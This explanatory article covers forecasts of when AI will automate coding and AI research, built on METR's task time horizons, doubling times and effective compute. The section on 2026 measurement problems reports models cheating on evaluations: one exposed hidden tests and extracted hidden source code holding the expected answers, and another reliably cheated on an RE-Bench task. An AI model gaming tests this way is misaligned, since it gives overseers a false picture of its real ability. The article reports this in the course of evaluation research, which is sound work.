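# Forecasting AI research automation from compute growth and task time horizons

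## What these models are and the terms they use

Since 2025 a small number of researchers have built quantitative models to estimate when AI systems will be able to do all of the programming at a leading AI company, and after that all of the research. The models draw on the growing length of the software tasks that AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step work on a computer with little supervision) can finish on their own. They also draw on the growth in computing power and research effort behind those agents. A hybrid model ties the growth in task length to the growth in computing power and research effort, instead of to calendar time alone. Older compute-threshold models estimate how much computing power a capability needs and predict that the capability will arrive when that much becomes available.

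Forecasters of AI research automation divide the work into coding and research taste. Coding covers writing experiments and the infrastructure that runs them. Research taste is skill in choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The coding milestone is called the "automated coder" or, in an earlier and stricter version, the "superhuman coder". The research milestone is called the "superhuman AI researcher". Eli Lifland, who co-wrote two of the forecasts, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the automation of AI research matters most to him, because AI capabilities might improve very quickly afterwards. But the best available trend is about coding, so he and his colleagues first forecast when coding will be automated and then reason about the rest.

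### The main models

In March 2025, Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on a set of software tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and plotted the length of task the agents could complete against each model's release date (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 2025). A month later, Lifland and Jurkovic extended that trend to forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive (*Timelines Forecast*, 2025). Their forecast was a supplement to AI 2027, a narrative scenario of how advanced AI might arrive. In November, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker worked out how the trend would change if growth in computing power slowed (*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, 2025). In December, the group behind AI 2027 rebuilt its forecast as a single simulation that runs from today's coding agents through full research automation and beyond (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures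 Model*, 2025). In February 2026, Thomas Kwa cut that model's 33 parameters to 8 (METR, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, 2026).

### Time horizon and doubling time

An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled human takes, not the time the agent takes. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take skilled humans two hours, though it might finish each in ten minutes.

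Kwa and colleagues used tasks that take people from seconds to hours. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. It takes eight hours to rewrite parts of a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs up to thirty times faster on a graphics processor.

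Agents fail at some short tasks and succeed at some long ones, so there is no clean cut-off to read from the results. Kwa and colleagues instead fit a curve for each agent:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The fit produces two numbers for each agent, h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which p is 0.8. It is shorter than h, but the gap is smaller when the curve is steeper. The forecasts of coding automation mostly use the 80% horizon.

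Lifland and Jurkovic add the condition that the agent must finish at least as quickly and cheaply as a human would. They say this would not have changed the March 2025 measurements, because the agents cost less than people at the time. The condition matters more for a forecast, because an agent that could do a month of engineering work only at a hundred times an engineer's salary would not replace anyone.

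The doubling time is the calendar time the time horizon takes to double. With a doubling time of four months, the horizon doubles three times a year, growing eightfold.

### Compute, software efficiency and effective compute

Compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers perform, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). AI companies use training compute to produce the final model and experiment compute to run research experiments, such as trial runs of a new training method. They also use compute to run finished models for users, but Whitfill and colleagues don't count this as research and development compute. More training compute directly makes the next model more capable, while more experiment compute helps researchers find better methods that every later training run can use.

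Software efficiency is how much capability current training methods get from a unit of compute, relative to a reference date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* illustrates this with simple graphs of capability against training compute. Each training method has a rising line, and a better method's line is further to the left because it reaches the same capability with less compute. The gain in software efficiency is the factor by which the required compute falls.

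Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. It is the compute a company would have needed to build the same model with the methods available at a fixed reference date. If a company trains this year's model with three times the compute of last year's, and its methods have become four times as efficient, its effective compute has grown by a factor of 3 × 4 = 12.

Forecasters usually work with the logarithm of this quantity because the two contributions then add. For example, a threefold rise is 1.58 doublings and a fourfold rise is 2, so together they make a twelvefold rise, or 3.58 doublings.

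Multiplying compute by software efficiency is a simplification. "Software" includes training data as well as algorithms, and Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for most of the gain. There is also evidence that efficiency depends on scale. Epoch AI cites a study that trained the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alongside an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's efficiency advantage grew from a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP to a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. These training runs were tiny by current standards, so the result may not carry over to large models. If it does, some apparent software progress comes from using more compute, and a company that stopped scaling up would also see smaller measured efficiency gains.

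### Why a straight line against the calendar is not enough

The simplest way to forecast, which needs none of this, is to plot time horizons on a logarithmic scale against release dates, draw a straight line through them, and extend it to whatever horizon seems sufficient for the work in question. As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose that the best agent has an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026, that the doubling time is 4 months, and that an agent could take over all coding once its horizon reached one work-year, or 2,000 hours. The horizon then has to grow by a factor of 2,000 / 3.1 = 645, or 9.3 doublings, which takes about 37 months. The line therefore reaches the target in June 2029.

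Kwa and colleagues made an extrapolation of this kind and themselves called it naive. AI Futures Project gives three reasons to go beyond it.

The inputs to AI progress will probably not keep growing at their present rates, because chip production, investment, energy supply and the pool of researchers all have limits. Lifland says on AXRP that AI companies have been adding research staff at a pace they could not sustain into the 2030s. This is hard to see in a trend of time horizon against calendar date, because its single slope combines the growth of the inputs with their effect on the horizon.

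To separate them, suppose that the 4-month doubling time occurred while effective compute was growing twelvefold a year, as in the example above. Each year the horizon then doubled three times while effective compute doubled 3.58 times, which is 0.84 horizon doublings per doubling of effective compute. If training compute grows only 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold, and software efficiency still improves fourfold, effective compute grows sixfold a year, or 2.58 doublings. The horizon then doubles 2.16 times a year, so its doubling time lengthens to about five and a half months and the 2,000-hour target moves to around September 2030. Even that date is optimistic, because experiments also need compute, and Whitfill and colleagues assume that software efficiency improves more slowly when growth in experiment compute slows.

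AI may also speed up its own development, which would steepen the trend. If agents write more of the code, researchers can run experiments sooner and find efficiency gains faster. The next model is then trained with more effective compute and does more of the coding. AI Futures Project thinks some such effect probably exists already but says its size is unclear.

Finally, successive doublings may get easier or harder. Lifland said on AXRP that his intuition is that an agent able to do a hundred-year task would need few new skills to do a five-hundred-year task, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks takes many. If so, growth is superexponential, meaning each doubling takes less time, or less added effective compute, than the one before. This is contested, and Lifland and Jurkovic also gave some weight to doublings getting slower. If every doubling in the example took 10% less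 time than the last, the 9.3 doublings would take 25 months instead of 37, and the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in June 2028.

Forecasts with the same starting horizon, target and initial doubling time can give dates more than two years apart. Past data may not settle which forecast to believe, because slower growth in compute could offset the effect of faster coding and leave the trend straight.

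### The steps of a forecast

A full hybrid forecast goes through the following chain.

1. Starting horizon: the 80% time horizon of the best agent on a known date.
2. Target horizon: the length at which an agent could take over all of a company's coding.
3. Link to compute: how many times the horizon doubles for each doubling of effective compute.
4. Curve shape: whether later doublings need the same amount of added effective compute as earlier ones, or less, or more.
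5. Research inputs: how fast training compute, experiment compute and the number of researchers will grow, and how much software efficiency they will yield.
6. Feedback: how much the AI's own work adds to the research effort.
7. Date: when the horizon reaches the target, and how much longer the automation of research takes after that.

Better software makes agents more capable, and more capable agents improve the software. Because of this feedback loop, forecasters calculate progress in small time steps. They also run the calculation many times with different parameter values, so the output is a spread of dates.

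Some steps have better evidence than others. Researchers can roughly measure a starting horizon. But Lifland said in the AXRP interview that the time-horizon approach is limited because the shape of a superexponential curve is very hard to set and because people disagree wildly about how capable an AI must be to replace all human coders. AI Futures Project states that only some of its parameter values are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. The dates also depend on assumptions. Lifland and Jurkovic, for example, assume no large catastrophe, no serious supply chain disruption, and no deliberate slowdown by governments or AI companies.

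Few of the models go through the whole chain.

| Work | What it projects | What drives the projection | Feedback from AI's own research work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | Time horizon | Calendar time | No |
| Lifland and Jurkovic | Arrival of the superhuman coder | A doubling time in months, with adjustments for faster AI progress | Yes |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | Training and experiment compute | No, by assumption |
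| AI Futures Project | Automation of coding, then of research | Effective compute, with time horizon as the measure of capability | Yes |
| METR (the simpler model) | Share of AI research tasks that AI can do | Effective compute | Yes |

Kwa's simpler model is only loosely a hybrid because it doesn't use the time horizon, which he considers too poorly defined to show whether growth is superexponential. METR's note instead takes the growth rate of software efficiency as a direct input, and the share of research tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The forecaster therefore has to estimate how much of AI research AI can already do and how quickly that share rises with effective compute, rather than a starting horizon and a target horizon.

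## Measuring today's time horizon and how fast it doubles

To extend the time-horizon trend, a forecaster needs to know today's horizon and how fast it doubles. Both numbers usually come from METR, the non-profit evaluation organisation where Kwa and colleagues did the original study. The doubling time has held up fairly well under re-examination, but the current horizon became much harder to measure during 2026 because the best agents could do most of METR's tasks.

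### Timing people and scoring agents

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 varied software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours, and RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research tasks of eight hours each. The other 66 tasks are single steps in a developer's work that take from 1 to 30 seconds. These short tasks made it possible to score models from before 2023.

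Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity made more than 800 timed attempts at these tasks. They had about five years' experience on average and knew the field, but had no background on the particular problem. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which is an average on a logarithmic scale. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. Researchers estimated the length of the 21 tasks that had no timings.

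Each agent then attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues estimated the horizon from a logistic curve, which requires each attempt to count as either a success or a failure, so they set a pass mark for tasks with graded scores. On RE-Bench, the pass mark was the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours.

The curve sometimes fits the data badly. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the method, cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when the study first came out in March 2025. It succeeded in roughly 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was estimated at 59 minutes. It had failed at everything between two and four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. With only 14 samples at these lengths, a few tasks could change the estimate a lot.

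The horizon also depends on which people are timed. Kwa and colleagues compared how long a small set of real changes to METR's own code took the code's maintainers and outside contractors. The contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long. The agents' success rates matched predictions based on the contractors' times but were lower than predictions based on the maintainers' times. A ten-hour horizon in METR's terms might therefore correspond to between half an hour and two hours of work by an engineer who knows the codebase.

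In the running example, if the target of 2,000 hours means a year's work by experienced staff, the forecaster has to convert the starting horizon of 3.1 hours to the same unit. The conversion adds 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 9 to 17 months at a doubling time of four months.

### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons. The gap depends on β, the slope of the fitted curve. Rearranging the curve's formula, with natural logarithms, gives:

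t80 = h / 4^(1/β)

Here t80 is the 80% horizon and h is the 50% horizon. The 4 is the odds of success at an 80% success rate, or four successes to one failure. When β is 1, the odds of success equal h divided by the task's length, so an agent reaches four-to-one odds on tasks a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. A β of 0.77 gives a sixfold gap between the two horizons, and a β of 2 would give a twofold gap.

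The measured slopes are shallow, meaning that success rates fall only gradually as tasks get longer. This is because tasks that take people equally long vary widely in how hard they are for AI. For the same reason, nobody knows much about how long a task AI can complete very reliably. With a slope of 1, the 95% horizon would be one nineteenth of the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues say they have too little data to estimate the 95% horizon with confidence.

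An error in the starting level shifts every date in a straight-line forecast by the same amount, which is the number of doublings in the error multiplied by the doubling time. An 80% horizon of 3.1 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of roughly 12 to 19 hours. If a forecaster mistakenly started from a 50% horizon of 15.5 hours instead of the 80% horizon, the line in the example would reach 2,000 hours in September 2028 instead of June 2029.

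The success rate makes almost no difference to how fast the time horizon doubles. From 2019 to early 2025, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207 days. Forecasters can therefore start from an 80% horizon and apply doubling times from 50% horizons, which METR reports more often, if they assume that the ratio between the two horizons stays about the same.

### How fast the horizon doubles

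The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to this trend and estimated that the horizon doubles every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They trust this slope more than any one model's horizon, because unusually easy tasks would raise every model's horizon together and leave the slope much the same.

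But o3 lay well above the line, which suggested that progress had sped up. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on an enlarged suite of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. On the new suite, the horizon doubled every 131 days among models released since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days, and every 89 days among models released since 2024. To cover the full period, METR combined the new scores with the old scores of models from before 2023, which it did not re-run, and got a doubling time of 196 days.

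Part of the change came from the new tasks. The old suite gave doubling times of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. On the new suite, the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, making the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things. Still, growth is faster in the more recent windows on both suites.

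Using a different benchmark can change the estimated doubling time by more than this. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source projects, and got a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. They suspect that the time estimates supplied with SWE-bench are too low for its easier issues, which would make progress look faster than it was.

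Estimates of the doubling time from later in 2026 are close to four months. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* uses METR's results file, with models up to April 2026, and reports a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023 and 188 days over the whole series. The newest figure is 3.6 months, which *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to METR's November 2026 update, as reported by The Information.

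The table applies each doubling time to the running example, which starts from 3.1 hours in May 2026.

| Models behind the estimate | Doubling time | Example reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original suite | 207 days | August 2031 |
| 2019 to late 2025, both suites joined | 196 days | May 2031 |
| 2023 to late 2025, new suite | 131 days | September 2029 |
| 2024 to late 2025, new suite | 89 days | August 2028 |
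| 2023 to April 2026 | 129 days | August 2029 |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | February 2029 |

The dates differ by up to three years even though the start and the target are the same. An error in the doubling time shifts the date more when the target is further away, unlike an error in the starting level.

None of the windows is clearly right. A long window includes several years in which companies built models quite differently. A short window has few data points. The new suite covers only 11 models that were state of the art at release, and the 89-day figure uses even fewer and has no confidence interval listed by METR. The estimate based on models since 2023 looks like the safest default, because it hardly moved when METR added models from early 2026. A forecaster who prefers 89 days needs a reason to think the pace of 2024 and 2025 will last.

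Uncertainty about the human times affects the doubling time much less than it affects the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, treats the human times as uncertain instead of exact. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. METR times a task from successful attempts only, although about half of the human attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks failed, and accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which corresponds to nearly five months in the running example.

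ErnestScribbler describes a bias that could change the doubling time, but outsiders can't test for it without more data from METR. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional. METR would then underestimate the newest models' horizons, and progress would be faster than the chart shows.

### What went wrong in 2026

METR (2026), written in January by one of the original study's main authors, warned that many people overstate the precision of these measurements. Several reasons to agree emerged over the following months.

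The first was a simple mistake in how METR handled regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values when data are sparse. In March, METR (2026) reported that the fix had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so it delays the date in the running example by a little over a month. The fix also flattens the trend slightly because it lowered the newest points most, so the doubling times from January are probably a few days too short.

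The shortage of long tasks is a bigger problem. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had human timings for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. METR treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, according to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR can estimate a model's time horizon accurately only if its suite has both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks were left to set an upper bound. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

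The estimate was double that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. But the bottom of the interval is below GPT-5.2's estimate of about six hours, and Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. The interval spans 3.7 doublings, or 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months.

Then, in June, the result came to depend on how METR scored cheating. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case the model packed code into its intermediate submissions that exposed a hidden set of tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

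| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None stated |

Each of these ways of scoring attempts that involved cheating has a flaw. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting all these attempts as failures can understate its ability. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. At a four-month doubling time, the gap between the lowest and highest estimates is about a year and a half of progress.

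METR considers none of the three measurements robust. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Because METR partly relied on the trend, its judgement isn't independent evidence for that trend.

A forecaster can avoid the problem by extrapolating from an older model that the suite could still measure. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 214 minutes on METR's January figures. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach about 17 hours nine months later, in May 2026. Dividing by 4 to 6 gives an 80% horizon of 2.8 to 4.2 hours. The March correction could lower both ends of that range by up to a fifth, but the running example's 3.1 hours is within the range with or without the correction. This method can't detect a recent change of pace, because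 it assumes the trend continued.

### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR replaced these estimates with results from a new set of tasks, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper's full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, the new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work. The lengths of the added long tasks are estimates, so human completion times are still uncertain.

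Faisal, citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and if the old gap between the 50% and 80% horizons still holds, the 80% horizon is now between 7 and 10 hours. This roughly agrees with the running example, whose horizon would have grown from 3.1 hours in May to 6.2 hours in September and 8.8 hours in November at a four-month doubling time. Restarting the example from 8 hours in November 2026, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, moves its date from June 2029 to March 2029.

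In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and estimated that the time horizon would reach one work-month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At the faster pace in the new figures, it would reach that length around the middle of 2027, because 167 hours is only about two more doublings from 40 hours.

The results were much weaker on tasks that call for judgement. METR's researchers scored new evaluations of AI systems that models had designed, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and said he was not surprised by the outcome.

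Newsroom America attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. A program can check the answer in these fields, but the method is harder to use when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. A work-week horizon on checkable tasks is therefore better evidence about automating coding than about research taste.

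It may also overstate what agents can do in a company's daily work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Agents can do worse on messy or open-ended work and still improve at it as fast as they do on cleaner work. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on the messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but their performance improved at a similar rate on both. If tasks that need judgement follow the same pattern, a forecaster can start from a shorter horizon for them and keep the same doubling time. But all of the tasks in that comparison were scored automatically, so it is weak evidence about work that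 only an expert can assess.

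## Deciding what counts as superhuman coding, and which horizon would mark it

To get a date from a starting horizon and a doubling time, a forecaster must also decide what an AI has to be able to do before coding counts as automated, and what time horizon an AI with that ability would have. Forecasters have defined the ability fairly exactly, but the horizon is mostly guesswork. The AI 2027 timelines forecast gives a central value from each of its two authors, and the values differ by a factor of 80.

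### Superhuman coder and automated coder

The AI 2027 forecast was about the superhuman coder (SC). AI Futures Project describes it as an AI that does as much coding on its own as an AI company would with 30 copies of each of its coders, all as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. Lifland and Jurkovic add that the company must be able to run enough copies of the AI to do this on 5% of its compute. A company with 200 engineers would need 6,000 agents, each finishing tasks in a thirtieth of the time the company's best engineer takes. The tasks include implementing experiments in any researcher's specialty, but not deciding which experiments to run.

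Lifland counts 30 copies at 30 times the speed as 27,000 times the labour, rather than the 900 times that multiplying copies by speed would give. He assumes that making coders 30 times faster is worth as much as having 30² = 900 times as many of them. Speed is worth more because extra coders have to divide up the work and wait for each other.

In December 2025, AI Futures Project switched to a weaker milestone, the automated coder (AC). Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the model, AI running on 5% of the company's compute would code as fast as the company's present human coders would without any AI. The AI doesn't have to be 30 times faster, but it must cover the whole range of coding work. If it did 90% of the work almost instantly and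 could not do the rest, the company would still need its engineers.

The same trend therefore reaches AC earlier than SC. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that going from an AI that codes at human speed and cost to one 30 times faster and cheaper would take four months, with an 80% interval from two weeks to two and a half years. They first estimated 6.9 months, but cut this because agents were already cheaper and faster than people on METR's tasks. In December 2025, Lifland found a mistake in the 6.9-month estimate: he had reasoned about speed and cost instead of speed and the number of copies. Without the mistake, he would have estimated between 0.7 and 1.9 years. A forecaster who switches from SC to AC might thus make their forecast date earlier by a few months to about two years without changing their mind about AI progress.

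The headline milestone has since changed again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, lead with the superhuman AI researcher, which they expect in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. That date, the AI 2027 date for SC and the April 2026 date for AC are forecasts of three different events.

### Which horizon to choose

METR's original extrapolation stopped at one work-month, or 167 hours, for two reasons, according to AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people who are given a month for a task could write large applications and make new scientific discoveries. A month is also about how long a new employee takes to become useful, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn a company's codebase as a new employee does. *Thoughts on extrapolating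 time horizons* compares a one-month task to a new hire's first project, and advises against extending the trend much beyond that length because AI will probably have started to speed up AI research by then.

Replacing every coder at an AI company could take much more than a new hire's skills. For the time horizon that would mark a superhuman coder (SC), Jurkovic chose a median of 1.5 work-months, with an 80% interval from 16 hours to two work-years. Lifland chose a median of ten work-years, with an interval from one month to 1,200 years.

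Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder (SC) would need a horizon of about six months on real work, measured by how long the work would take the best people with strong incentives. He then converted this to METR's scale, on which he thinks horizons come out too long. METR's tasks leave out some of the difficulties of real projects, and the people METR timed were competent but often new to the codebase and not experts in the task. The conversion raised his median twentyfold, and he doesn't take a 1,200-year horizon on this scale to mean that programmers carry out plans that long. He also saw a reason to adjust downward, because METR scores some work more harshly than a real employer would.

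Jurkovic argued that AI might outperform people at many coding tasks once its horizon reached about 90 minutes, because the people METR timed would themselves have a horizon of only about that length. AI Futures Project thinks the human figure is low mostly because people give up on artificial tasks when the pay is limited. If so, it is weak evidence that a short horizon would be enough for superhuman coding.

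The choice of target horizon matters. In the running example, the horizon starts at 3.1 hours in May 2026 and doubles every four months, so reaching a target of H hours takes log2(H / 3.1) doublings.

| Target for the 80% horizon | Hours | Doublings | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (METR) | 167 | 5.8 | April 2028 |
| 1.5 work-months (Jurkovic's median for SC) | 250 | 6.3 | June 2028 |
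| One work-year (Kokotajlo's median for AC from April 2026) | 2,000 | 9.3 | June 2029 |
| Three work-years (Kokotajlo's earlier median for AC) | 6,000 | 10.9 | Turn of 2029–30 |
| Ten work-years (Lifland's median for SC) | 20,000 | 12.7 | Mid-2030 |
| 1,200 work-years (top of Lifland's interval) | 2.4 million | 19.6 | November 2032 |

Each date is when the horizon reaches the target, so the SC rows leave out the extra time needed to meet the speed and cost requirements. The longest target is more than 14,000 times the shortest, but their dates are less than five years apart. With a doubling time of seven months, they would be about eight years apart. The choice of target therefore matters more to someone who expects slow progress.

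Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, asked in December 2025 whether a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would be enough or whether AI would need a 100-year horizon. His median estimate then was three years. In April 2026 he lowered it to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the running example, that cut removes 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months. In the same update he shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. This has a larger effect, reducing the time to reach a horizon of three work-years from 60 months to 44.

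Opus 4.6 thus affected his forecast twice, through the measured trend and through the target. This is reasonable if the model was more useful in practice than he expected from its measured horizon. But if he was impressed by the same benchmark results that had already raised the trend, he double-counted that evidence.

The choice of 80% reliability is also a judgement. Lifland and Jurkovic think an AI whose skills were as even as human coders' could replace them with a success rate somewhat below 50%, because METR times tasks only from successful attempts and even an equally skilled human team would often miss that standard. But the AI systems of 2025 had much more uneven skills, and ten times as long on a task they had failed helped them only a little, so they might have needed more than 90%. Lifland and Jurkovic expected SC to have more even skills and settled on 80%, partly because METR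 publishes time horizons at that reliability. They treat any remaining doubt about reliability as doubt about the required horizon.

### Whether any finite horizon is enough

According to Kokotajlo, the natural reading of a horizon is that an employer should use the AI for coding tasks much shorter than its horizon and hire a person for much longer ones. On this reading, people still outperform an AI with a ten-year horizon on sufficiently long projects. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches.

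METR instead scores how often an agent succeeds, without comparing that rate to a person's. Lifland and Jurkovic point out that the horizon stays finite as long as success rates keep falling with task length, however good the AI is. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, gave Lifland an extreme example in which only one person in 10,000 can do a certain kind of task, and that person takes an hour. An AI that succeeds 30% of the time is far better at these tasks than people are, but its 50% horizon is below one hour. Lifland would rather time a suitable person and assume that they always finish eventually.

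A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project blog argued for a finite target. An engineer who works for 40 years and spends a quarter of that time on engineering does ten years of engineering in a career. By the reader's reasoning, an AI that is 80% reliable on ten-year tasks would already be superhuman.

I think this supports using a finite target for AC, because an AC only has to replace a company's existing engineers, who divide long projects into shorter pieces. But an AI would also have to divide the projects, and nobody has measured what horizon that takes.

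In August 2026 the forecasters themselves accepted the objection. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite horizon does. This is one reason they now give most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work.

The choice of target also depends on the expected shape of the trend. If the horizon is about to rise rapidly towards infinity, a target a thousand times higher adds almost no time. If the trend is exponential, it adds ten doublings, or 40 months in the running example. Kokotajlo says that switching to an exponential trend would change how he interprets horizons, so it is unclear what horizon he would then require for AC. The running example applies his one-year target to an exponential trend, so its date of June 2029 isn't a version of his forecast.

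### Why company work is harder than the benchmark

METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, require little knowledge of a particular codebase, and involve no back-and-forth with a person. The measurements therefore can't show whether an AI with a three-year horizon could run a three-year project alone or would need regular feedback from a manager.

Passing automatic tests is also a lower standard than producing work that a company would accept. METR later found, according to a review of the study by Kwa and colleagues, that the maintainers of the open-source projects in SWE-bench would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, because the changes broke the project's conventions, damaged unrelated code or didn't fix the problem.

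In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that horizons on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies are a third to a half as long as on METR's suite. A gap of this size delays the forecast date in the running example by four to six months. He doesn't think the gap is growing quickly.

For software that is easy and cheap to check and needs few new ideas, the gap runs in the other direction and is much larger. Greenblatt put the 50% horizon on such tasks at a month to several years as of March 2026, if the AI could spend about as much as a human would cost. That is around 20 times the horizon on METR's suite, though he had expected a factor of about four. A twentyfold difference is 4.3 doublings, or 17 months in the running example. He thinks the 90% horizon on these tasks is far shorter,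 so a forecaster should not just multiply the 80% starting horizon by 20.

Greenblatt's explanation is that the AI can write a set of tests and then keep changing its program until it passes them. The tests catch most of its bad decisions before they do lasting damage. Easy checking also helps earlier, during reinforcement learning.

His evidence includes two software projects that would each take 3 to 30 person-years. AI agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, with one to two hours of written guidance from him and some later reminders. The code quality was low, and he didn't disclose what the projects were, so outsiders can't check the result. He also tried an AI research task that was easy to check but called for good ideas. The agents made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress on it, mostly because they were bad at finding ideas and deciding which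 to pursue.

Greenblatt says that little of today's AI research is easy to check and also needs few ideas. His examples include writing a fast version of a precisely specified experiment, building simple internal tools, and testing prompts against a cheap benchmark. Optimising a full training run doesn't qualify, because checking the result takes expensive experiments. He expects that excellent performance on the easily checked work alone would give AI companies a moderate speed-up before something else held them back.

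If his estimates are right, agents passed METR's one-month mark at 50% reliability on one kind of software early in 2026, while AC was still some way off. A target horizon is therefore of little use unless the forecaster also states which tasks it applies to.

### The benchmarks-and-gaps method

Lifland and Jurkovic's other method, benchmarks and gaps, estimates these differences separately instead of including them in a longer target horizon. It starts from the date when AI reaches the top of RE-Bench, a benchmark of eight-hour machine-learning tasks. They defined this as an average score of 1.5 on five of the seven tasks, roughly what they think the best human could achieve. The median person scored 0.66 in eight hours. They left out one task because agents could succeed by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. An S-shaped curve fitted to past high scores reached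 1.5 during 2026.

They then listed the abilities such an AI would still lack and arranged them as milestones, each strictly harder than the last. They estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

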